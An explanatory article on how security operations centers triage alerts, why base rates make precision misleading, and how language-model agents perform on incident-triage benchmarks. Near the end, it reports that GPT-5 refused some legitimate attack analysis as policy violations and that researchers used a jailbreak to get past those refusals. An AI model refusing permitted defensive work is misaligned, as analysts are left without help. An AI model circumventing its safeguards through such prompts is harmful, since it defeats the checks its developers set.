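# How reliably AI classifies and summarises security incidents, and when a person should decide

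## How a security team turns alerts into incidents

A security operations center (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Large companies and public bodies often run their own, while others pay an outside firm. The staff, called analysts, spend much of their day on alerts, short notices that software produces when recorded activity matches a pattern associated with attacks. Most alerts turn out to concern legitimate activity, but the team has to find the few that do not in time to respond. AI systems now do parts of this work that people previously did by hand. They label alerts as malicious or harmless, start countermeasures, and write the summaries people use to decide what to do next.

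### Analysts and their tiers

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), a survey of the research, describes the usual four tiers of staff. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, triage alerts, deciding whether to close each one or pass it on for fuller investigation. Tier 2 carries out that investigation and repairs any damage. Tier 3, the most experienced group, handles major incidents and looks for attackers whom no alert has caught. Tier 4 manages the center.

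Real teams follow these tiers loosely. No two of the thousands of SOCs are organised in exactly the same way, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from MITRE, a US not-for-profit research company. A small business may have no SOC, only an employee who does the same work alongside other duties. For automation, the number of tiers matters less than the split between a quick first decision, which every alert needs, and a slow investigation, which only a few alerts get.

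Escalation means passing an alert or a decision to a person, or to a more senior person. Most research on triage uses the word in this broad sense. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "escalation" for adding resources or time to a case and "elevation" for bringing in higher management.

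### Three kinds of tool

Analysts monitor an organisation's computers through logs, which are records that machines and programs keep of events such as logins, downloads and connections. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers these logs into one searchable store. According to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, the platform holds a baseline of normal activity and a set of rules and filters, and it raises an alert when the logs depart from the baseline or match a rule. A rule can be a simple threshold, such as fifty failed logins in a minute, or it can combine events from several machines. Analysts also query the store directly to see what happened around an alert.

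A SIEM covers only the machines that send it logs. The agencies give the example of an organisation that forwards logs from ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, the Windows servers that manage accounts and logins. The SIEM cannot detect what happens on the other two, so it raises no alerts there for analysts to triage, however skilled they are.

Endpoint detection and response software (EDR) runs on individual computers, such as laptops, phones and servers, which are called endpoints. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House budget office memorandum on the adoption of EDR across US federal agencies, defines it as continuous real-time monitoring and collection of endpoint data, combined with rules-based automated response and analysis. An EDR record can show which program started another, under whose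 account and with what command. MITRE reports that practitioners generally consider endpoint data more informative than network traffic for both detecting and confirming an intrusion. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a companion to the Australian guide, puts EDR logs first in a rough order of what to feed into a SIEM.

The third tool, a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, runs playbooks, which are response procedures that the team writes in advance. The platform can carry out some or all of a playbook's steps without a person. Typical steps are cutting a machine off from the network, blocking traffic or revoking a user's credentials. In *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*, the agencies stress that SOAR does not replace human responders, and warn that a badly configured platform may treat ordinary behaviour as an attack and disrupt the organisation's own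 services. They advise organisations not to adopt SOAR until they have an experienced team and a well-established SIEM.

The boundaries between the products are blurry. Some SOAR platforms include a SIEM, and EDR software can take automatic action of its own.

### Events, alerts and incidents

An event is any observable occurrence that involves a computing system. Nelson and colleagues give the examples of a login attempt and installing a software update. The vast majority of events are of no interest for security.

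An alert is a notice that a detection rule or model has matched some recorded activity. Often the match is correct but the activity is legitimate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls this a benign trigger. An analyst can dismiss a benign trigger only after checking the local context, meaning what is normal for that user on that machine in that organisation. The alert rarely contains this information.

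An incident is one or more alerts that the team has judged to be a real security problem in need of a response. The statutory definition that Nelson and colleagues quote is independent of that judgement: an incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. They also describe a separate step in which an organisation *declares* an incident, once the activity meets criteria it defined earlier. Triage goes wrong in two ways: the team may fail to declare an incident while an attacker is copying files, or it may declare one over an administrator's clumsy maintenance script.

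### One alert from start to finish

In an invented example, the spreadsheet program on a laptop in a company's accounts department starts PowerShell, a Windows tool for running typed commands, at 02:14 on a Tuesday. PowerShell then connects to an address on the internet. The EDR software records both events and forwards them to the SIEM, where they match a rule. The rule exists because attackers often hide commands inside office documents, and a spreadsheet seldom has a good reason to start a command tool. The SIEM creates an alert and marks it high priority.

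The tier 1 analyst on the night shift opens the alert. It lists two programs, a laptop, a user and a time, which is not enough to decide anything. She searches the SIEM to find out which file was open and where it came from, whether this laptop has done the same thing on other nights, whether any other laptops have done it, and who owns the address.

Her verdict, the label that triage gives an alert, is "malicious" if the file arrived by email that afternoon from a stranger and no machine in the company has contacted the address before. She closes the alert as a benign trigger if the same laptop has done the same thing on the first Tuesday of every month for two years, the finance department wrote the file, and the address belongs to the bank that supplies its exchange rates. Many real cases fall between these, and the sensible verdict is then "uncertain", which sends the alert up to tier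 2.

If the activity is malicious, a playbook isolates the laptop, blocks the address and revokes the user's credentials, while a tier 2 analyst looks for the same file elsewhere and declares an incident. Somebody then has to write it up. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the team track each incident with a summary, the related technical traces, the status and expected time frame of every assigned action, and the next steps. At eight in the morning, the head of IT, who has not seen the logs, uses that summary to decide whether to take the payroll system offline.

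AI now enters this sequence at three points:

- **Classifying.** The system takes the alert, gathers some or all of the evidence, and gives the verdict.
- **Acting.** The system selects or starts the playbook.
- **Briefing.** The system writes the summary that the head of IT reads.

Mistakes have different effects at each point. A wrong verdict of "benign" leaves the attacker in place, and nobody notices. A wrong action cuts a clerk off from her work, and she calls to report it within minutes. A wrong sentence in a briefing reaches someone who is about to make an expensive decision and could find the error only by going back to the logs.

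### Language models and agents

The newer systems are built on language models. A language model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers or more. Its developers train it on web pages, books, conversations and code until it can estimate how likely any sequence of words is. Habibzadeh and colleagues explain that the models most common in current research generate their output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Given the text of an alert and an instruction to label it, such a model produces a label, usually with reasons.

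That process doesn't look anything up. Its output depends on the training and the text the user supplies, and neither includes the fact that a certain spreadsheet fetches exchange rates on the first Tuesday of the month unless someone adds it.

The usual remedy is a tool-using agent, which is a language model combined with a program that can carry out its requests. If the model outputs a search query, for example, the program runs it on the SIEM, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model outputs a verdict or the agent reaches its step limit. The agent can only use the tools that its builders connect. It can investigate with read-only access to the SIEM, and it can also take laptops off the network if it has access to the SOAR platform.

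### From rules to language models

Automated detection began with hand-written rules, and much of it still uses them. Snort and Suricata, two widely used open-source intrusion detectors, rely mainly on signatures of known attacks. Broad rules produce many alerts, so researchers looked for ways to group and rank them. Tsegai and colleagues sort this work into three types. Log anomaly detection learns the usual order of entries in a log and flags departures from it. Contextual correlation groups related events. DeepCASE, for example, clusters similar sequences of security events so that an operator can review them together. Provenance analysis builds a graph of which program or file caused which other activity, and one such system, NoDoze, scores each alert against the history in the graph. From 2023, researchers and vendors began to apply language models to the same problem.

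According to Tsegai and colleagues, agents differ from earlier systems in that they choose which evidence to gather. The earlier systems could take in a lot of context, but they processed it by a fixed procedure and could not look for more when the evidence was too thin. In the invented case, an anomaly detector might score the PowerShell launch as rare and stop there, while an agent can go on to search for the origin of the file. The agent can also fail to search, or search poorly and draw the wrong conclusion from the result. Tsegai and colleagues caution that access to tools does not by itself make an investigation reliable.

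### Why the two errors are unequal

The two kinds of wrong triage verdict have different consequences. Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may receive no further review, so closing a real attack lets it continue undetected, while escalating harmless activity takes up an analyst's attention. If the night analyst wrongly escalates the spreadsheet alert, a tier 2 colleague loses perhaps twenty minutes, whereas nobody has any reason to reopen the alert if she wrongly closes it.

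Needless escalations are also easier to count than wrongful closures. After a needless escalation, the next person looks, finds nothing and records that, so a SOC can count these mistakes from its own files. A wrongful closure does more harm but leaves no such record, and the SOC will usually learn of it only if the attack is later discovered some other way.

The breach at Capita, a large British outsourcing company, illustrates how much can depend on one alert, although the failure there was delay rather than a wrong verdict. The timeline comes from the *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*, issued by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). At 07:52 on 22 March 2023 a malicious file landed on an employee's device. A high-priority alert, the second most serious of Capita's four levels, followed at 08:00. Capita aimed to respond to such alerts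 within one hour, and at about 08:50 the SOC received a further notice about the missed deadline. At 12:21 the attacker logged in to another machine with a domain administrator account, which has sweeping rights across a network. The SOC did not quarantine the original device until 18:07 on 24 March, some 58 hours after the attacker got in. By then the attacker had a foothold elsewhere, and went on to copy nearly a terabyte of data and deploy ransomware. The theft affected 6.6 million people, and Capita paid a £14m fine, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

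The same case complicates the asymmetry, because an attack usually sets off more than one alert. Capita's security platform identified password theft on the same device on 23 March, and staff noticed suspicious activity on three more devices on 28 March, a day before the copying of data began. A team that wrongly closes one alert therefore often has another chance to catch the attack. But the delay is dangerous. Nelson and colleagues observe that the signs of an incident may become more obvious later in an attack, when its scope and impact may also be much larger.

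Second, a needless escalation does little harm on its own, but many of them can delay the response to real attacks because they wait in the same queue. Capita's alert had a high priority from the start, but it still sat in the queue. The ICO found that the SOC was understaffed and had fallen well short of its response targets for at least six months before the breach. A triage system that escalated every alert would never wrongly close one, but analysts would still have to read them all. The greater harm from wrongly closing an alert is a good reason to require stronger evidence for closing than for escalating. How much stronger depends on how many alerts the analysts can read.

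## What it means for a classification to be right

In the spreadsheet example, the detection rule worked correctly, because a spreadsheet did start PowerShell. The analyst who closed the alert because the file only fetches exchange rates was also correct. The rule checks whether a pattern occurred, while the analyst decides whether the activity was an attack. A claim about "false positives" can refer to either judgement, and the two give very different numbers.

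### The four outcomes

To score triage, researchers usually count an alert as positive if it comes from an attack and as negative if it doesn't. The system flags an alert by passing it to a person, whether the verdict is "malicious" or "uncertain", and closes the rest. Each alert then has one of four outcomes:

- A true positive (TP) is an attack alert that the system flags.
- A false negative (FN) is an attack alert that the system closes.
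- A false positive (FP) is an alert about legitimate activity that the system flags.
- A true negative (TN) is an alert about legitimate activity that the system closes.

Some false positives start as false alarms, where a faulty rule fires on something it was never meant to catch. Others start as benign triggers, where the rule works as intended but the activity is harmless, like the spreadsheet that fetches exchange rates. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, at the University of Oxford, surveyed 20 security practitioners and then studied the views of 21 in more depth. The practitioners attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. An engineer can repair a faulty rule, but narrowing a working one to avoid benign triggers may let through the attacks it exists to catch.

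The best available count comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper by Yang, Chen and colleagues. They worked with the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing center at the University of Illinois. Two of the SOC's analysts helped them sort 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

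| Cause | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker compromised a system or caused damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | The rule matched correctly, but the activity had a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | No confident explanation | 3,422,763 | 24% |

False alarms have no separate row. They are counted among the unknowns, which may also include attacks that the SOC missed. The figure for benign triggers is a minimum, because the team required clear evidence before using the label. The category is also broad, and includes about 2.6 million notices of logging failures, which have nothing to do with attacks. These figures come from one SOC, on a network that is partly open to outside researchers. Alerts from endpoint software could divide up quite differently.

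### Hard cases

Suppose a stranger's machine scans the center's network for openings and a router blocks it. It is accurate to call this failed attack attempt "malicious", but nobody has anything to fix. About 97% of the attempts that Yang and colleagues counted were scans like this, and sending them all to analysts would overwhelm the team.

They aren't always irrelevant, though. In November 2021 an intruder got into one of the center's servers through a database account with no password. Yang and colleagues searched the connection records and found that the same address had scanned at least 175 of the center's machines on five separate days about a month earlier, including the server later broken into. Each scan raised one alert. Closing those five alerts was reasonable at the time, but recording them as harmless would have been a mistake. A verdict such as "malicious, blocked, no action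 needed" can separate the label from the decision and leave a record of the scans to find later.

Researchers also disagree about how to score such alerts. ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues built from a staged attack, labels an alert as attack-related if it matches any recorded step of the attack. Of its 225 attack alerts, 220 come from the attacker's probing of websites for hidden directories and weak points. A scan that Yang and colleagues would class as a failed attempt can therefore count as attack-related in ALERT-BENCH, so a system's recall under one definition is a poor predictor of its recall under the other.

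An authorised penetration test, in which a company pays outsiders to attack it, is a benign trigger. The traffic may look exactly like a real attack, and only the permission differs. At the centre, outside testers and auditors accounted for 2.7 million alerts, nearly a fifth of the total. The analysts could recognise these alerts because they had a list of the vendors' addresses, but such lists are rarely complete. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and not documented.

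If an analyst had escalated that scanner's alerts, the verdict would have been wrong but reasonable given the evidence. An analyst can also close an alert without looking at it and be right because it happens to be harmless. Error rates measure only whether the verdict matched the facts, so they count that lucky closure as correct. This is one reason to read a system's investigations as well as its score.

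The administrator's script is the most ordinary of the hard cases. Suppose it logs in to two hundred machines overnight to install an update, and this matches a rule for spotting stolen accounts. The alert is a benign trigger, but closing every future alert of that kind would be risky, because an attacker who steals the administrator's password could produce the same alert. For 3 of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues found a log line with the opposite label that was identical apart from its timestamp and process number. A verdict therefore applies only to the occasion it was made for, and sometimes nothing in the alert itself can show which verdict is right.

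### Verdict, severity and type

Severity is an estimate of how much harm the activity would do if it were real, or how quickly someone should look at it, and it is separate from the verdict. At the center, 92% of the penetration-testing alerts concerned Log4j, a flaw in widely used software that let attackers run their own commands on a victim's server. An alert about Log4j deserves a high severity, but the right verdict for these alerts was "benign".

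Some products report an alert's priority separately from whether it is a real threat. CrowdStrike, a security company, describes a triage tool that gives each alert a priority level, a classification as true or false positive, and a recommended action. A tool that produces a single risk score is harder to assess, because a score of 40 out of 100 might mean either that the activity is probably harmless or that it is certainly an attack on a machine that holds nothing of value. An analyst would close the alert only in the first case.

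A system can get the verdict right and the type of incident wrong. The eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against the alerts include stolen accounts that sent spam, a server that helped flood other networks with traffic, and an insider who used the center's machines to mine cryptocurrency. If a system labels the insider's mining as an outside intrusion, the alert still reaches a person, but the response may follow the wrong playbook. A score for naming the type of attack therefore can't replace a score for triage.

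### The measures, worked through on 10,000 alerts

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 alerts, 100 (1%) come from attacks and 9,900 from legitimate activity. A triage system flags 95 of the attack alerts (95%) and closes the other 5. It also mistakenly flags 495 of the alerts from legitimate activity (5%) and closes the other 9,405. The last column of the table gives the results for a program that closes every alert.

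| Measure | Formula | Triage system | Close everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 95 / 100 = 95% | 0% |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 5 / 100 = 5% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 495 / 9,900 = 5% | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 95 / 590 = 16% | undefined |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 9,405 / 9,410 = 99.95% | 99% |
| Investigation load | (TP + FP) / all alerts | 590 / 10,000 = 5.9% | 0% |
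| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all alerts | 9,500 / 10,000 = 95% | 99% |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is higher for the useless program than for the useful one because legitimate alerts are so numerous that performance on them determines the score.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. The system wrongly flags only 5% of legitimate alerts, yet 84% of the alerts it sends to analysts are legitimate, so its precision is 16%. The 5% is its 495 mistakes divided by all legitimate alerts, and the 84% is the same 495 divided by all the alerts sent to analysts. A vendor will naturally prefer to quote the 5%, which doesn't show how much of an analyst's queue is legitimate.

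Negative predictive value is the share of closed alerts that were in fact harmless. When attacks are rare, it is close to 100% for almost any system. If the system in the example caught only half the attacks, its negative predictive value would fall only from 99.95% to 99.47%. Closing alerts at random would score about 99%. A buyer therefore can't judge a claim that "99% of our closures are correct" without knowing what share of the alerts were attacks.

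Investigation load, the share of alerts that a person must read, also needs to be reported with recall, because the program that closes everything has a perfect load of zero. Many papers also report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR / (P + R). In the example, F1 is about 0.28. F1 doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does, so a SOC can't use it to judge whether a missed attack is as bad as ten needless escalations or ten thousand.

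These measures all count alerts, but a SOC cares about attacks. Of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues tied to successful attacks, 1,101 came from the database break-in, 12 from a second attack and 1 from a third. A system that flagged all the break-in's alerts and no others would have a recall of nearly 99% but miss two of the three attacks. Conversely, a system could wrongly close a thousand of the break-in's alerts and still detect the break-in from the rest.

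Triage recall also excludes attacks that never raised a relevant alert. The network alerts did not reveal four of the center's eleven attacks. Users reported two, and outside parties or other tools revealed the other two. A triage system that read only those alerts could not have caught these four, even with perfect recall.

### The base-rate argument

The low precision in the example follows from the base rate, the share of alerts that come from real attacks. Axelsson made this argument for security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starting with a medical case. In that case, a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does. People tend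 to ignore the rarity of the disease when they estimate this chance, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

The same reasoning gives a formula for precision. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is almost 1, and the denominator is mostly *f*. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If its recall drops to 70%, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. If it still catches every intrusion but its false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what an intrusion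 detector can do more than missed detections do.

In the 10,000-alert example, too, raising recall from 95% to 100% increases precision from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% increases it from 16% to 49%.

Axelsson's figures were assumptions, and his unit was the raw log record. One might expect the problem to fade in triage, since detection rules have already thrown out most of the harmless records. The measurements from Illinois suggest otherwise. Even among alerts, only about 1 in 13,000 belonged to a successful attack. But that number depends on the definition of an attack, as do the results of applying the same hypothetical system (95% recall, 5% false-positive rate) to different sets of alerts:

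| Set of alerts | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, successful attacks only | 0.008% | 0.15% |
| The worked example | 1% | 16% |
| ALERT-BENCH sample | 18% | 81% |
| Illinois, successful and failed attacks | 27% | 88% |

The calculation probably overstates precision in the first row. A real system would probably flag many failed attacks, which count as mistakes there, so its false-positive rate would be well above 5%. Still, the range is wide enough that a precision figure is meaningless without a base rate and a definition of "attack". Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers test their systems with as few as one attack in 10,000 examples, and note that existing public datasets are usually much more balanced.

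Base rates explain why analysts see so many harmless alerts, but they don't justify missed attacks in an automated system. A system can have excellent precision and still close half of the attacks as harmless. Only recall measures those misses, and calculating it requires somebody to know which alerts were attacks.

### Where the right answers come from

The ground truth is the set of answers researchers score a system against. For security alerts, it comes from analysts' labels, staged attacks, or attacks discovered later, and each source is prone to different errors.

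Analysts' labels are the most plentiful because a working SOC produces them every day, but they include the analysts' mistakes. Good labels are also hard to produce. After extensive manual work with two people who knew the network, a quarter of the Illinois alerts still had no explanation. If a researcher drops these alerts, the test includes only cases that people could solve. If the researcher instead counts them all as harmless, the system is marked correct for closing any attack among them.

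Researchers who stage an attack know what happened because they carried it out. ALERT-BENCH replays the logs of such an attack and treats every alert that matches no recorded attack step as benign. This gives every alert a definite label, including those an analyst would have missed, so staged attacks are the best source for measuring recall. They are less realistic, however, because they happen in concentrated bursts and the surrounding traffic tends to lack the undocumented scanners and old exceptions of a real network. Yang and colleagues knew of no public benchmark that modelled failed attempts and benign triggers as separate categories.

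Later discovery of an attack is the most convincing evidence that an alert was real, but it also takes the longest to get. The Illinois SOC's forensic reports cover 227 successful attacks over twenty years. Investigations took 53 days on average in the 28 cases since 2016 with usable dates, and only 54% of the reports establish when the attack began. Matching alerts to attacks also requires judgement. The researchers linked them by address and by day, so the intruder's five early scans don't count towards the 1,101 alerts of the database break-in. Recall measured this way will tend to be too high, because attacks that nobody discovered are missing from the total.

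### Why agreement with analysts is not correctness

Vendors rarely have staged attacks or forensic reports for their customers' networks, so they often report how frequently their software agrees with the customers' analysts. Agreement can be high even if both are wrong.

Software and analysts can agree often because attacks are rare. If only successful attacks count as real, a program that closed every one of the Illinois alerts would match a perfect analyst 99.99% of the time. Agreement can also arise because the analyst and the software read the same alert, with little detail in it, and make the same mistake, or because one of them copies the other. Elastic, a search and security company, describes triage agents that look up how analysts closed similar cases in the previous 30 days and read their notes before deciding on a new one. This is a sensible way to supply local context, but if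 the team habitually dismisses some kind of real attack, the agent will learn to do the same, and the measured agreement will rise.

In August 2026 Stellar Cyber, which sells a security operations platform, announced that its Auto Triage software had reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time. The announcement, published by Help Net Security as *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, cites "an independent study" of 138,475 alerts from 124 days of customer trials but names no author for it. The data came from end-of-trial reports. Customers submitted these reports, according to the announcement, but received them, according to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026). If customers received the reports, someone else wrote them, probably Stellar Cyber.

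On 138,475 alerts, 0.3% is about 415 disagreements. Neither account separates the attacks that the software closed from the harmless alerts that it escalated. All 415 could be needless escalations, which would take some of the analysts' time, or all could be missed attacks.

The total number of verdicts is also uncertain. According to the announcement, the software closed 64% of all 138,475 alerts as false positives, escalated 15% as real threats and filed the rest as informational. That would make about 88,600 closures. But Help Net Security reports 8,047 closures, also given as 64% of all verdicts, and 1,875 escalations. Those counts imply about 12,570 verdicts, roughly one for every eleven alerts. If the 99.7% refers to these verdicts, there were about 38 disagreements, and nobody has explained what happened to the other 126,000 alerts.

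However, the software can't have achieved its score by closing every case, because it escalated 15% of them and the analysts rarely objected. If the analysts' verdicts were always right, the software would have caught about 98% of the attacks even if every disagreement was a missed attack, whichever total is used. The reliability of the result therefore depends almost entirely on the quality and independence of the analysts' verdicts.

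The analyst's judgement may not be independent of the software's. According to Stellar Cyber's product manual, *Alert Auto Triage*, the software classifies alerts before the analyst reviews them, and the analyst can then confirm or override the verdict. The analyst's feedback also shapes later verdicts. An analyst who sees "false positive" already filled in, with reasons attached, is judging less independently than one who starts with a blank form. If the trials counted an untouched verdict as agreement, they also counted alerts that the analyst never opened.

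The 15% figure also needs a definition of "real threat". It is more than a thousand times the share of successful attacks in Illinois. Stellar Cyber's customers presumably had different alerts, and the announcement mentions models trained on phishing patterns, so many of the "real threats" may have been phishing emails that harmed nobody. In that case, a system could agree with analysts on thousands of routine emails and still close an alert that preceded a serious breach.

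A customer could check the closures by having analysts label a random sample without seeing the software's classifications. Because attacks are rare, the sample would have to be large. In the 10,000-alert example, the software closes 9,410 alerts, 5 of them attacks. A random sample of 500 closures would contain no attacks about three times in four, and the team might wrongly conclude that the software had missed none. Planting staged attacks among the live alerts is a more efficient test because the team knows how many there are to find, but it measures recall only for the kinds of attack the team planted.

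## How language models classify alerts and why they miss attacks

Several research teams have tested language models on staged attacks, using systems that differ mainly in how evidence reaches the model. In the simplest design, the model reads the text a program supplies and outputs a label. In the most elaborate, one agent searches the logs and others check its conclusion before the alert can close. All these designs use general-purpose language models, whereas CrowdStrike's tool uses a classifier trained specifically for triage.

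### One-pass labelling

A one-pass system puts the alert and a fixed portion of the logs into the model's input, and the model outputs a label with reasons. In the spreadsheet example, the input might hold everything the laptop recorded in the ten minutes around 02:14. It would show PowerShell starting and connecting to the internet, but not that the same thing happens every month.

Logs are also too long to give to a model all at once. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) worked with audit logs, in which the operating system records which program opened a file, started another program or contacted another machine. One five-minute recording had 1.2 million lines. They condensed the logs so that each line names a program, an action and its target, which reduced that recording to 5,198 lines. They then gave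 the model the condensed logs in separate chunks of 400 lines. If the steps of an attack fall into different chunks, the model never processes them together.

The AuditBench benchmark has 51 short scenarios. The researchers recorded 25 on their own virtual machines and took the other 26 from OpTC, a large public collection of logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that includes staged attacks. When triaging the OpTC scenarios, all five models flagged every attack, but they differed greatly in how much harmless activity they also flagged.

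| Model | Attack scenarios flagged | Harmless chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) |

The two Gemini models' perfect recall is weak evidence that they can recognise attacks. An attack counted as caught if the model flagged any chunk of its scenario, and each scenario had three to seven chunks. A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would catch nearly every attack.

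Anand and colleagues examined every false alarm that at least four of the models shared, 19 across all their tasks. In 18 of them, the models' stated reasons relied heavily on names. One harmless machine ran a script called "login_keys_64bit.bat", which GPT-5 mini treated as a sign of password theft. Another had a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Unlike a one-pass system, which has to judge by the name, an analyst would find out who wrote the script before deciding.

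Seemingly minor changes to the input also changed the scores a lot. Eight of the triage scenarios exist both as original logs and in condensed form. GPT-5 mini caught all three attacks among them in the original logs and none in the condensed version. A revised prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's F1 on the condensed triage scenarios from 0.17 to 0.45 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.22 to 0.13. These numbers are rough because there were so few attacks, but they suggest that an error rate applies only to the combination of model, prompt and log format it was measured on, so a SOC that changes any of the three should measure it again.

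### A fixed workflow of prepared queries

A fixed workflow fetches evidence with queries that engineers wrote beforehand. The model may choose among the queries, but ordinary code sets the order of the steps and limits how often they repeat. This makes the system predictable, but it tends to miss evidence that the queries don't cover.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built such a workflow around logs from Suricata, the intrusion detector. It runs as follows:

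1. A program counts the events in the logs and lists the most frequent alert types and addresses.
2. The model reads the alert and this overview. It picks up to four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and must supply keywords for a text search of the other logs.
3. A program checks the queries, runs them and returns at most five rows for each.
4. A separate call to the model summarises the findings.
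5. A final call reads only that summary and outputs "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or requests one more round.

The restriction in step 5 keeps the input short, but it also means that a detail missing from the summary cannot affect the verdict.

The researchers invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and attached it to two half-hour stretches of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack and the other during a quiet period. They ran each case 100 times with each of four models.

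| Model | Attack case: malicious / uncertain / benign | Quiet case: malicious / uncertain / benign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 14 / 85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 10 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 15 / 4 | 0 / 48 / 52 |

The models labelled the attack "malicious" in 93% of runs on average, against 0% when they received only the alert and the overview. GPT-5 mini did best on the attack, but in 100 runs of the quiet case it never closed the case. It requested a second round in 98 of those runs and still ended at "uncertain". If a SOC sends uncertain alerts to an analyst, using this model would leave analysts with just as many alerts to read, although the SOC could put the "malicious" ones at the top of the queue.

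The comparison with 0% also exaggerates the gain. The paper's text describes the simpler setup as calling the attack benign, but its table shows "uncertain" in 264 of the 400 runs. If uncertain alerts go to a person, the workflow is still a useful improvement, raising the share of attack runs that reach an analyst from 66% to 98% and the share of quiet runs that close from 44% to 57%. These four percentages are calculated from the paper's tables.

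The bigger limitation is that the 800 runs of the workflow covered only two cases. Repeated runs show how consistent a model is on the same input, but they provide very little evidence of how it would handle other attacks. This attack was also conspicuous, with 286 failed logins to a single account. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

### Agents that choose their own searches

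An agent can follow a lead that nobody anticipated, but it can also search in the wrong place. Agents usually use a pattern called ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which the model outputs a short piece of reasoning before each tool request.

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested agents of this kind on 25 incidents from training platforms for security staff. Their benchmark, SIABench, has 229 questions, such as which address scanned the network. To answer them, the agent examines evidence such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and it can run command-line tools and install new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 11 models, answered an average of 82% of each incident's questions correctly, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every question right in 5.

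The gap between those two kinds of score arises partly because an early mistake can make later questions unanswerable. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic can't answer any question about its contents. Jajodia and colleagues list this dependence between questions as the main cause of failure for both leading models, ahead of badly formed commands. Among the weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B ran out of turns on 63% of the questions, usually while repeating the same command, and GPT-4o gave up on 26%. When asked for the source of a scan, weaker models tended to name the address with the most traffic, while stronger ones looked for the pattern of connections that a scan produces.

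GPT-5 also returned policy-violation errors, because analysing an attack can look like preparing one. The researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety rules, to get it through all the scenarios. A SOC that used the model as supplied might have had to finish the interrupted investigations by hand.

SIABench has a separate triage test of 135 network alerts, of which 55 came from attacks and 80 were false alarms. Jajodia and colleagues report strong results for the four models they tested. However, each alert came with a recording of the relevant traffic, so the models did not have to work out where to look.

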